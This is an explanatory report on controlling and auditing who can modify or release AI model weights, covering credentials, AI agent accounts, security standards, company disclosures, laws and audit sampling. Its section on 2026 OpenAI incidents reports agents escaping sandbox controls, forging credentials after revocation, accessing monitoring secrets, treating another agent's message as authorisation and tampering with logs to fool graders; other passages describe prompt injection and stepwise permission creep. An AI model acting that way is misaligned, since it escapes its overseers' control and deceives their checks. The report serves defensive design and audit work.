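To replace a key safely, an administrator creates a second key, switches the job to it, checks in the log that nothing still uses the old key, and then revokes the old key. People are tempted to skip the last step because an unknown script may depend on the old key. If they do, two keys work instead of one, and the developer's records may still show that the rotation is complete.

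Retiring a credential can be just as incomplete. Hugging Face had announced the end of an older kind of organisation token, and these tokens could no longer write. Lanyado found that they could still read, and used one to download a private Microsoft model. Hugging Face fixed this after his report. A developer should test whether a retired credential still works rather than trust the announcement.

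It helps to give a service account an end date. If release-bot expires every year unless its owner renews it, forgetting to renew it stops new releases but leaves the current model running. This does fairly little harm and is much easier to notice than an account that nobody needs any more.

### When the account belongs to an AI agent

An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and running commands. Developers use agents to write code, run tests and maintain pipelines, so agents need accounts too. An agent could use release-bot's account in place of the script, but the auditor would then be much less certain what the account will do.

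A script uses only the rights its code calls on, so its unused rights matter mainly if somebody steals the account or edits the code. An auditor can read the script and predict its next release. An agent decides what to do as it works, so the auditor has to assume that it could use any permission in its effective access.

More people can influence an agent, too. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output can override the ones an agent was given. If the agent that prepares releases also reads bug reports, anyone who can file a bug report may be able to influence a release. If the agent has a promotion right, those people belong on the auditor's list, which is a good reason not to give the agent that right.

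Agents can also change access rules gradually. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) analyses a generic AI company whose agents can write to its code and deployment systems. It points out that code reviewers evaluate each change separately, so they may miss the combined effect of many small ones. An agent might widen release-bot's permissions in five steps, each of which looks reasonable to a different reviewer. Recalculating effective access after every change would catch this better than adding another reviewer.

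Keeping the credential away from the agent solves part of the problem. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* evaluates a design in which a vault stands between the agent and the credential. An agent that never sees a credential can't paste it into a log. But if the vault carries out whatever the agent requests, the agent still has the credential's rights.

### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

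The best evidence about agents and access comes from OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, when its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number of agents involved in unsanctioned communication at about 1,200.

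The agents gained kinds of access that would worry an auditor of a release system. OpenAI reports that on 19 July they obtained administrator access to one of its research clusters. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they could read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring as well as the systems it covers.

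Withdrawing the agents' access didn't keep them out. In June they had gained administrator rights over an internal service for software packages and created two administrator accounts there. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July and revoked their credentials, but by 13 July they had forged new ones. An access review might have found the two accounts, since nobody had requested them. A forged credential needn't appear on any list of accounts, so the log of its use may be the only trace. An alert about unusual identity-related activity led OpenAI to the intrusion on 19 July.

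In one exchange, an agent paused because it recognised that it shouldn't run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation. An agent that prepares model releases could make the same mistake with a message that looks like an approval. The developer therefore has to keep approvals in a record that agents can't write to, and the software that moves the label has to check that record. The developer also shouldn't count two agents as two approvers, since these agents readily adopted each other's goals.

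OpenAI found that agents persisted when they were stuck. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (about 22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An agent told to release version 12 by Friday could also get stuck if the second approver was on holiday. It may not look for a way to release without approval, but the developer would be unwise to leave one available.

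These events don't show how often an agent would bypass a release approval. None of the published accounts describes agents promoting a model or altering its weights, and the tests had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. With ChatGPT's instructions and software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Independent evidence is also limited, because investigators from METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. What is known about the cluster therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

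Instructions help, but restricting an agent's permissions is safer. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model because of incidents in which it had acted without permission. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. An agent might forget a rule against moving the production label, but this matters much less if it has no right to move the label.

Monitoring is a weak substitute for that limit, partly because it takes time. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something concerning. If staff can't rule out a false alarm in another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. An agent can move a label in seconds, so customers might use an unapproved model for an hour even if everyone responded on time. METR (2026) also reported in June that companies' monitoring systems caught many harmful actions but varied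 in quality, and that agents could disable or fool some of them.

The logs need protection for the same reason. Greenblatt reports that agents tried to tamper with logs to deceive the software that scored their tests. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs that its graders and monitors used. A developer can make the same claim about its release records only if agents have no write access to them.

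As part of its response, OpenAI locked down the weights of the models involved. It reported that it had shut down all work with them by 23 July, but found another saved version from the same family still in use on 29 July. A developer that wants to withdraw agents' access to weights first needs a complete list of where the weights are.

The invented developer can sensibly let an agent run tests, register a candidate version and request approval. A fixed script that the agent can't edit then moves the label as release-bot. The agent should have no right to approve versions, change the approver list, overwrite approved weights or alter the logs and monitoring that cover its own work.

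### Whose identity an agent should use

It is still unsettled whether an agent should have its own account or use the account of the person it works for. NIST's general rules for accounts can accommodate either.

If an agent uses a person's account, it can never do more than that person could. When she changes jobs, her agent's access changes with hers, and the developer has no extra account to review. But the developer then can't tell her actions from the agent's in the log. The agent also gets all her rights, even if she asked it only to summarise test results.

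If an AI agent has its own account, it can have a few narrow rights and a separate record of its actions, and the developer can shut it off without locking anybody out. The main objection to a separate account is that people may use the agent to exceed their own permissions. If an agent that can edit the production model's registry entry takes requests from every researcher, then every researcher can in effect edit that entry. The agent's account also needs an owner, like any other service account.

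A compromise is to record the identities of both the agent and the person it works for, and allow an action only if both have the right to do it. A researcher then can't use the agent to get around limits on her own rights, and the agent gains no extra rights when it works for an administrator. This seems the best choice near a release system, though every system that handles the request must pass on both identities. It also leaves open whose rights should apply when one agent gives work to another, or when a task continues after the person has left.

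Even the overlap can be too much access when it includes the right to approve. Suppose one of the six approvers asks an assistant on her laptop to clear her pending requests, and the assistant approves version 12 using her account. The registry then records a valid approval from someone who has never looked at the model. The developer can make this much harder by requiring approvers to touch a hardware security key for each approval while the screen shows the version number.

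## What do AI developers disclose, and what do standards and laws require, about access to weights?

An outsider can't count the people and programs able to change a release at a real AI company the way the auditor did at the invented developer. The public evidence consists of security guidance, companies' own reports and a few new laws. Most of it stems from fear of model theft, so it covers copying weights in much more detail than replacing or releasing them without approval.

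### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organisation RAND, is the usual reference point. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each level should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of limits on access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a log of who used them |
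| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stay on servers; the security team removes permissions that people no longer need |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A few central storage locations; a cap on the number of people with access |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | A wait of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that controls access to weights |
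| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, with supervision for everyone who enters |

Measures against insiders start only at SL3, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. Its main advice for dealing with them is to reduce the number of people with access to the weights. At SL3 it suggests these caps:

- 100 people can run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits how much data comes out.
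- 50 people can work with the weights directly on an isolated network.
- 20 people can make copies.

Nobody should have permanent access, and each full copy should need approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The caps are therefore a compromise between opinions, and nobody has shown that risk rises more sharply once more than 20 people can copy weights.

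The number of people with access matters partly because they could pool their access. In one of RAND's examples, each researcher can take out 1 GB of data a month. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to steal a 1,000 GB model, but someone who controlled 50 accounts would need only 20 months. RAND also advises developers to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the data, because compressed copies can still work well. That would reduce the 20 months to two.

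A limit on outgoing data does not stop someone from putting a different file into storage. RAND's report covers only theft, copying and imitation, not the integrity of models (whether anyone has tampered with them). A developer could let only 20 people copy its weights but let 200 move the production label, because moving the label takes no data out.

Some of the SL3 measures would help with release approval anyway. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and RAND warns that nobody should be able to bypass this by forcing a change through or editing files directly. Developers should also check the software that protects the weights against a read-only reference copy, and RAND notes that they could extend this check to the integrity of the whole system.

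RAND didn't intend the levels as a standard for certifying companies. If a company says it has reached SL3, a reader still needs to know which measures it adopted and who checked them.

### The SL5 draft

In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published a draft SL5 standard, which sets out specific controls for RAND's highest security level. The draft, version 0.1, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The aim is to give AI companies the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

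The draft requires dual authorization for operations on weights, and at least one of the two people must be a custodian from the highest of five staff levels. Software should enforce this, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. The draft repeats NIST's caution about emergencies but doesn't settle which exceptions to allow.

An engineer at the invented developer who wanted to overwrite version 12's file would then need a second person. But each organisation decides which commands need two people, so if the developer counted only copying and deleting as operations on weights, one person could still move the production label.

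The five staff levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, determine how closely the company vets and monitors people:

- SenL-1 is for ordinary company access. Staff at this level and SenL-2 sign a confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring.
- SenL-3 adds a duty to report foreign contacts and restrictions on second jobs.
- SenL-4 adds interviews with the employee and their references, notice of travel, and acceptance of dual authorization.
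- SenL-5 is for weight custodians, who also accept restrictions after they leave the company.

The company rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough against a determined state, and list this among the draft's open questions.

The weights themselves stay in "weight enclaves", isolated areas within a network that has no outside connections. Each enclave occupies a single building. Only tested and signed code can run there, nobody can write code interactively, and the hardware limits how much data can leave. An enclave would block one way of gaining release-bot's rights, because an engineer couldn't run a changed script beside the weights until it had been tested and signed.

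It is less clear how a model in an enclave would reach customers. The draft's network is for developing and training models and using them inside the company. In a talk the year before, Thiergart (2025, in *Security*) listed as an open question whether a company could keep running models for users at SL5. If a developer keeps its best-protected copy in an enclave and serves customers from another, it still has to control who can replace the second copy.

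The draft goes further than RAND by aiming to protect the integrity and availability of models as well as their secrecy. It also treats a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, as a possible insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the developer's systems. But version 0.1 contains no measures specifically for this threat. Many of its defences against spies should help, though interviews and background checks are no use for deciding which access rights to give an AI agent.

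### What the companies disclose

Companies' statements about access can describe plans, binding commitments or finished work, and the three are easy to confuse. Anthropic's documents show the difference most clearly because they cover the same subject over several years.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable. In October 2024 the company added a description of its plans for stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. Staff would get only temporary access to weights, after a prompt on a hardware security key, a written justification and another employee's approval. Several people would have to authorise access, and production code would need review. Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place.

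In a May 2025 report on putting ASL-3 into effect, Anthropic listed two-party authorization, change management and limits on outgoing data among the security measures it had implemented. Their stated purpose was to protect weights from non-state attackers. The summary of the report doesn't specify whether two people also had to approve replacing a file or releasing a model.

The same month, Anthropic narrowed the commitment behind those measures. A revised footnote excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the ASL-3 security standard, which had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The policy defined a sophisticated insider by permissions rather than skill, as someone who has permanent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. At the invented developer, the term would cover the cloud administrators and probably everyone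 who can write to weight storage, who are the people an auditor of release approvals most needs to know about.

Outsiders have also disputed whether Anthropic met the commitment that remained. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online forum post, points out that the policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and argues that this includes teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The dispute was partly about how to classify employees of partner companies who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. Neither side could settle it from public documents.

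Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Zvi's commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new version requires the company's security to protect against insiders. He reports that it also refers to RAND's SL4 and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. That recommendation is weaker than a promise about Anthropic's own systems. Applied to a release gate, it would mean that even the chief executive couldn't release a model alone.

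Later reports disclose some gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring didn't yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that monitoring now covered most other internal use of AI agents based on its most advanced models. The company was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These controls address mistakes more directly than deliberate misuse.

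According to the August report, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters that block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. An auditor who compared the hash of the file in service with the approved hash would therefore find a match even if someone had served the weights to the public without Fable 5's filters, a release nobody had approved. For this reason, the right to change filters should be controlled alongside the right to change weights.

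Other leading developers describe weight access in less detail or in different terms. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an early OpenAI statement that outsiders used the company's most capable models through an online service, which kept the weights under control. The statement did not explain how employees reached the models. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) went further and described a rule requiring more than one party to approve access to storage holding sensitive weights.

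Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security roughly in line with RAND's levels, up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* would limit access to a high-risk model to a core research team, and access to a critical-risk model to a small number of experts. xAI's 2025 *Risk Management Framework* describes security strong enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models.

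| Company | Disclosure | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Temporary access and multi-party authorization, 2024 | Non-binding plan, partly in place |
| Anthropic | Two-party authorization, 2025 | Reported as done |
| Anthropic | No ASL-3 commitment on insiders who have access to weights, 2025 | Limit on a commitment |
| Anthropic | Incomplete monitoring of staff and clusters, 2026 | Reported gap |
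| OpenAI | Several approvals for access to sensitive weight storage, 2024 | Reported as done |
| Google DeepMind | RAND levels matched to dangerous capabilities, 2025 | Recommendation |
| Meta | A core team, or a small number of experts, 2025 | Commitment that depends on the model's risk |
| xAI | Protection against theft by non-state attackers, 2025 | Company's own assessment |

These are all the companies' descriptions of themselves. Meta's commitment is the most specific about who can access the weights, but "a small number" could mean five people or fifty. It also doesn't state whether those people can only use the model or can also change it.

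For METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), Anthropic provided nonpublic evidence, including a version of its report with five passages that aren't in the public version. In its separate *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines how Anthropic assessed the risks of automated research, METR reports receiving a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Both reviews give Anthropic's reasoning outside scrutiny, but neither tests two-party authorization in a way that would let an auditor rely on it.

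*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, which would normally test access rights from inside the company. The scores measure what companies have written down, and their actual controls may be better or worse.

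### What the laws require

A vague policy is a bigger problem when the law depends on it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. As Stelling and colleagues explain, developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

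The code's security commitment covers risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". An appendix lists specific measures, and signatories can substitute others that achieve the same objectives. Only people and software that need access to unreleased weights should have it, and the developer should audit that access at least every six months. The developer should also run background checks on staff and contractors who can read or write those weights, or who could reasonably obtain such access. This last category is close to the concept of effective access, because it includes people who have no access rights today but could get them.

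These duties last until the developer publishes the weights for download or deletes them, so they apply while customers are using the model. The code doesn't explain in detail what counts as an unauthorised release. The term certainly seems to cover leaking the weights to the public, and it may also cover serving customers a version that nobody approved. If it does, this would be the provision that most directly concerns a registry's approvals.

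California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers tampering as well as theft, and employees as well as outsiders. But the law lets the developer choose the controls, so a developer might promise two approvals for every change to the weights, or only "appropriate" restrictions.

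The word "unreleased" is also ambiguous. If it refers to weights that the public can't download, the duty covers a model such as the invented developer's version 12 throughout its life. If it refers to models that aren't yet in use, the duty ends when the model goes into service, which is when a swapped file would start to affect customers. The first reading makes more sense, since weights behind an online service are still worth stealing.

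SB 53 also requires the framework to describe how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding to deploy a model. This requirement doesn't cover who has the technical ability to release one, so a company could carefully review version 12 while a single administrator remained able to release version 13. The critical safety incidents that developers must report include unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or theft, but only if it results in death or injury. If someone at the invented developer released an unapproved version for 25 minutes and nobody was hurt, the company probably wouldn't have to report it on that ground.

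Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Precise promises are easier to enforce, so a cautious company has a reason to promise less.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026, explains that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it requires annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The other two state laws have no such requirement.

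If the auditors compare a developer's conduct with its own framework, those audits will reveal more about access when the framework makes specific promises. Auditors can check the registry and storage to see whether "no one person can replace or release model weights", but they would struggle to show that a developer had broken a promise of "strict access controls".

| Document | Theft of weights | Unauthorised modification | Unapproved release |
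|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's levels | Yes | Outside their scope, though some measures help | No |
| SL5 draft | Yes | Yes | Only if the organisation requires two people for it |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Partly, through limits on access and checks on people who can write | It names unauthorised releases but doesn't define them closely |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes, for unreleased weights | Covers the decision to deploy, not who has the technical power |

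### How secure the companies are now

Public estimates of companies' security levels are few and mostly informal. In May 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads a group of security specialists from across the industry, thought that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have started on parts of SL4, while some were much further behind. This is an informed impression, but she stressed that no company had stated it publicly. She also said that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops. RAND's SL2 forbids this, so any company that allowed it hadn't finished SL2.

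That estimate is now a year and a half old. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a more recent RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), deals mainly with protecting research ideas. It renames the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from its own. The report suggests that most leading developers might already be taking the measures in its lower levels. This is tentative, because the report was meant to describe levels of protection, not to inspect companies.

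There is less doubt about SL5, the top level of the scale. RAND judged it impossible in 2024, and the 2026 draft still treats it as a goal for 2028 or later.

Even a reliable estimate of a company's security level would reveal little about how it approves releases, because a company at SL3 might still let every model owner move the production label.

Part of the difficulty is that there is no agreed method for checking these companies. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field most needed. Protocols for auditing the security of AI companies and systems ranked seventh in importance. Some of the report's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendation. The ranking is still plausible, because outsiders have been able to establish little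 by other means.

### Whether companies should publish more

Stelling and colleagues give several reasons for assessing companies' policies in public that also support publishing more detail. When one company commits to a measure, others find it harder to call the measure impractical. Regulators and investors can compare companies, and anyone can notice when a later version weakens a promise. Anthropic's footnote on insiders is an example of this. Critics could object to the narrower commitment because the company published both the change and a record of it.

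The main objection to disclosure is that details help attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out the company's safety goals, leaves out some passages to protect intellectual property and avoid telling attackers too much about current defences. Some details are clearly worth keeping secret. For example, RAND describes planting fake copies of weights that set off an alarm when opened, which wouldn't work if the company published their location.

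However, withholding parts of the roadmap from the public does little to guard against employees who might misuse the weights. Anthropic shares the full roadmap with all its full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company.

One compromise is to show the full evidence to independent reviewers and publish their conclusions, so that the public has to trust the reviewers but doesn't have to rely on the company's word alone. Anthropic takes a similar approach in its *Sabotage Risk Report*, promising some outside reviewers access to the redacted text and asking them whether each redaction was appropriate. Since April 2026, the company's trust has also been able to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

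Companies could also publish numbers without names or system details. The hypothetical developer could disclose that 37 identities can affect a release, that 33 of them can do so alone, and that it reviews their access every quarter. An attacker would learn that there are 33 useful accounts but not which ones, and most attackers would already assume that such accounts exist.

Companies could also count differently, which is a harder problem. A less candid developer could truthfully report that six people approve its releases, leave out the other 31 identities, and look safer than a competitor that counted every identity. Published numbers would be useful only if companies agreed on what to count and someone independent repeated the count.

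## How does an auditor test who had access over the period?

An independent auditor who repeated the invented developer's count of 37 identities would learn only who could affect a release on the day of the count. To rely on the registry's approvals for a whole year, the auditor needs to know who could have affected a release at any time that year.

The auditor starts by defining the period and the systems to be covered, then collects lists of every identity and access right and verifies that the lists are complete. They must be complete before testing begins because even a careful test can't find someone who is missing from them. The auditor next assesses the design of the controls, meaning whether they would work if everyone followed them, and then tests whether people did follow them.

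### The period and the systems

Suppose the audit covers 1 January to 31 December and the auditor arrives on 15 January the following year. The systems to be tested include the registry, weight storage, the serving software, the release pipeline, the sign-on service and the cloud platform they run on, because each can be used to change what customers receive.

How much to test depends on how complex the systems are. For simple purchased software, AUASB suggests that an auditor can look at access reviews instead of how the company grants and withdraws access. For large or complex systems, its examples include access reviews, how access is granted and withdrawn, and limits on administrators at every layer. A registry with separate storage and an automated pipeline seems closer to the complex kind.

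The controls may also have changed during the year. If the developer gave release-bot the sole right to move the production label on 1 July, the auditor has two sets of controls to test. The PCAOB lets an auditor skip controls that have been replaced when the opinion concerns only the year's end, but not when the auditor's assessment depends on how the old controls worked. An auditor relying on approvals given in March therefore has to test the controls in place then.

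### Why a list from the audit date isn't enough

If an auditor asked an administrator in January for everyone who has promotion rights, the list would omit the engineer whose token kept working from 3 March to 20 May. It would also omit a cloud administrator who gave himself write access to storage for an hour in February.

A better method is to start with a list from 1 January and apply every later change in the logs. Suppose 41 identities could affect a release on 1 January, nine new ones gained that ability during the year, and 13 lost it. The closing list should then contain 41 + 9 − 13 = 37 identities. If it contains 38, the log is missing a change or one of the lists is wrong. The auditor should compare names as well as totals, because two errors can cancel out. In total, 41 + 9 = 50 different identities could affect a release at some point in the year, 13 more than the closing list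 should contain.

This check misses the administrator's one-hour right if the log lacks both its grant and its removal, because the totals still agree. The auditor therefore has to find out whether logging ran all year and who could switch it off or edit the records.

Records of access during the period often no longer exist. Amazon's cloud keeps its default event history for only 90 days, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, so an auditor who opened the history on 15 January would find nothing from before 17 October. Each search covers only one account and one region, so a developer with several of either needs several searches.

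The default history records changes to permissions but not to stored files. AWS classifies writing an object to S3 storage as a "data event", which customers have to pay to log. Without data event logging, the history might show who could have overwritten version 12's weights in November but not whether anyone did. Nobody can add the missing entries later, so a developer that expects an audit has to turn on fuller logging before the period begins.

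The auditor can still use the short default history to check the developer's own archive. AWS describes this history as immutable, and changes to a customer's logging settings don't affect it. If the archive lacks entries that the default history contains for November, the auditor has good reason to doubt the archive for March.

FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities* describes an inspector general's audit of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The audit found that all of the agency's more than 76,000 network users had access to a highly privileged service account, so any of them could have changed passwords and access permissions. CBP attributed its failings partly to human error and partly to being unable to track accurately how access had changed over time. Without an accurate history, an agency can correct its current permissions but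 still not know who held them earlier.

### Proving that the lists are complete

PCAOB's *AS 1105* requires auditors who use a company's own information to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the controls meant to ensure them. For a list of access rights, the auditor can begin by checking the query that produced it, which GAO calls verifying the extraction parameters. A filter for "active users" would omit a deactivated employee whose token still works, and a query run in one MLflow workspace would miss access rights in the others.

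The auditor can then look for identities missing from the list. The logs record every identity that registered a version, moved the production label or wrote to weight storage during the year. If any of these isn't on the list of those able to do so, the list is incomplete. An identity that never used its rights won't appear in the logs, so to find those, the auditor has to recalculate effective access from the permissions themselves.

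The Cloud Security Alliance wants the inventory to distinguish people, service accounts and AI agents, and wants auditors to check that automated pipelines don't create credentials the inventory doesn't list. The distinction helps when auditors later match accounts to HR records, because service accounts don't have any.

The HR records need the same scrutiny. The Washington Times (2024) describes TIGTA's *Former Contractor Employees Retained Access to IRS Facilities, Systems, and Equipment* (2024), an audit of the US tax agency by its inspector general. The newspaper reports that the agency listed 18,454 active contractor employees in April 2023, although about a tenth should have been listed as gone. Thirteen former contractors still had network access. In nearly 300 cases the auditors couldn't work out what access a former contractor might have, because the agency couldn't identify the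 number it used to track that person.

Someone matching the invented developer's leavers to its registry accounts could run into the same problem if HR uses employee numbers and the registry uses nicknames. The software would report "no match" both for a leaver with no account and for one whose account is under a nickname. The auditor should investigate unmatched records on both sides and not count them as passes.

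### Testing the design

To test a control's design under PCAOB standards, an auditor determines whether it would achieve its purpose if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. A walkthrough is usually enough. The auditor follows one release from the training run to the file that customers received, using the same screens and documents as the staff, and asks at each step what could go wrong.

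At the invented developer, an auditor might find during a walkthrough of the leaver process that the IT department's checklist doesn't mention personal registry tokens. The auditor would then record the fault and look for the tokens directly, instead of testing whether staff completed every checklist.

Manuals and flowcharts can help explain a design, but GAO warns that they aren't evidence that anyone follows it. Both GAO and PCAOB also treat answers from staff as insufficient on their own. PCAOB ranks four ways of testing, from weakest to strongest: asking about the work, watching someone do it, inspecting records, and repeating the work independently.

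### Matching leavers and movers to their rights

Suppose 40 people with access to the developer's release systems left during the year, and three of them kept some access. An auditor who picks ten leavers at random could easily miss all three. The chance that the first of the three falls outside the sample is 30 in 40. If it does, the chance for the next is 29 in 39, and then 28 in 38:

(30 × 29 × 28) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 0.41

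So the auditor has a 41% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance is still about 12% with a sample of 20, and it doesn't fall below 5% until the sample reaches 25. At that size, checking the other 15 is hardly any more work. The sample of ten also has only about a 1% chance of including all three, so even an auditor who found a problem would probably not know its full extent.

Software can compare all 40 leavers with every account, token, grant and model ownership, and it will find all three if the data are complete. If HR never recorded one of the three as having left, the comparison will always miss that person.

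For each leaver, the auditor should compare the date of departure with the date their last access right ended, as well as checking current status. Checking current status alone would miss the engineer whose token stayed valid for 78 days after she left.

A sample can still prove that a control failed. *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP's IT Access Control* (Jamison, 2026) reports that, after employees left, CBP didn't promptly disable 20% of the accounts that auditors sampled. The PCAOB notes that concluding a control isn't working generally takes less evidence than concluding that it is. But a sample can't identify late removals outside it, and for promotion rights the auditor needs to identify every late removal to find out whether anybody used the access in the meantime.

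For movers, the auditor gets a list of everyone whose job, department or manager changed, uses software to flag each right they kept from before the change, and judges whether the new job needed it. Software should also check for forbidden combinations of rights on every day of the year. A check on a single day could miss the conflict if the researcher who became an approver on 1 June gave up her ownership of the production model two weeks later.

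### Tracing new grants to approvals

For new access, the auditor has to start from the rights the systems granted and look for an approval for each. Starting from the approved requests would only show that the administrators carried them out, and would miss any right that someone granted without a request.

Suppose the logs contain 600 grants in the release systems. GAO tells auditors to use statistical sampling for larger populations like this, and notes that automated tools can test every item instead. To plan a sample, the auditor defines what counts as a deviation and decides, among other things, what deviation rate is tolerable and how confident to be that the true rate is lower. If the auditor will tolerate 5%, wants 95% confidence and expects no deviations, a random sample of 59 grants is enough, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05.

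That may be good enough for ordinary office software, but 5% of 600 is 30 grants, and any one of them might let someone release a model alone. So a clean sample of 59 is weak evidence that nobody received a promotion right without approval.

The two methods work well together. Software can check whether each of the 600 grants has a request with the same name, the same right and an earlier date. This check doesn't show whether the approver understood the request or had the authority to approve it, so the auditor reads a sample of grants to find out. The auditor should also read every grant that allows one of the five actions that can change a release. The PCAOB calls this selecting specific items and warns that the results can't be projected to the other grants.

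If the developer's systems grant access in different ways, the auditor may need separate samples. GAO allows one combined population only if the process and its approvals are consistent across systems. At the invented developer, direct grants in MLflow and roles in the cloud platform probably can't be combined.

### Access reviews and emergency uses

For controls that operate too rarely for statistical sampling to be practical, GAO suggests how many occasions to test. The last column below gives the chance that an auditor who picks occasions at random will miss the faulty one if there is only one.

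| How often the control operates | Times a year | GAO's number to test | Chance of missing one faulty occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Monthly | 12 | 2 to 4 | 83% to 67% |
| Twice a month | 24 | 3 to 8 | 88% to 67% |
| Weekly | 52 | 5 to 9 | 90% to 83% |

These chances are less alarming than they look, because GAO expects auditors to rely more on other evidence when a control operates infrequently. An auditor who has matched every leaver to every right already knows a good deal about whether the reviews worked. GAO also accepts that the auditor may need to test every occasion of a control that operates only once or twice a year, as many access reviews do. The invented developer holds four reviews, and testing all four seems worth the modest extra work because a promotion right missed in one review could last until the next.

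To reperform the April review, the auditor rebuilds the list of rights as it stood that day and compares it with the list the reviewers received. Before looking at the reviewers' decisions, the auditor picks some of the rights and decides whether each holder needed them, checking job records and consulting someone who knows the work. The auditor then checks the systems to confirm that the rights the reviewers refused were removed. Where the auditor and the reviewer disagree, the reviewer may be correct, since a manager can know about a handover that was never recorded.

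The PCAOB also has auditors vary their tests from year to year, because staff who knew that the auditor always picked April and October might take less care in other months.

The break-glass account was used five times in the year, so the auditor can inspect every use. The auditor starts with the sign-in log, because the safe's register would omit anyone who got the password another way. For each sign-in, the auditor looks for an incident, a named person, a record of what that person did and a later review. The use on 24 August has no review. If the log had shown no sign-ins, GAO would still want the auditor to corroborate that, for example by confirming that the log was recording on the days when staff held drills.

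### Trying to release an unapproved version

The most direct test is to try to get past the gate. The auditor needs written permission and a copy of the release system that has the same settings as the real one but serves no customers. A tiny, harmless model can stand in for version 12.

The choice of account matters. A newly created test account has none of the rights that people collect over the years, so it could fail where a real researcher would succeed. It's better to copy the effective access of a researcher who has changed teams a few times. Using that account, the auditor tries to:

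- move the production label to a version with one approval
- set the approval tag by hand
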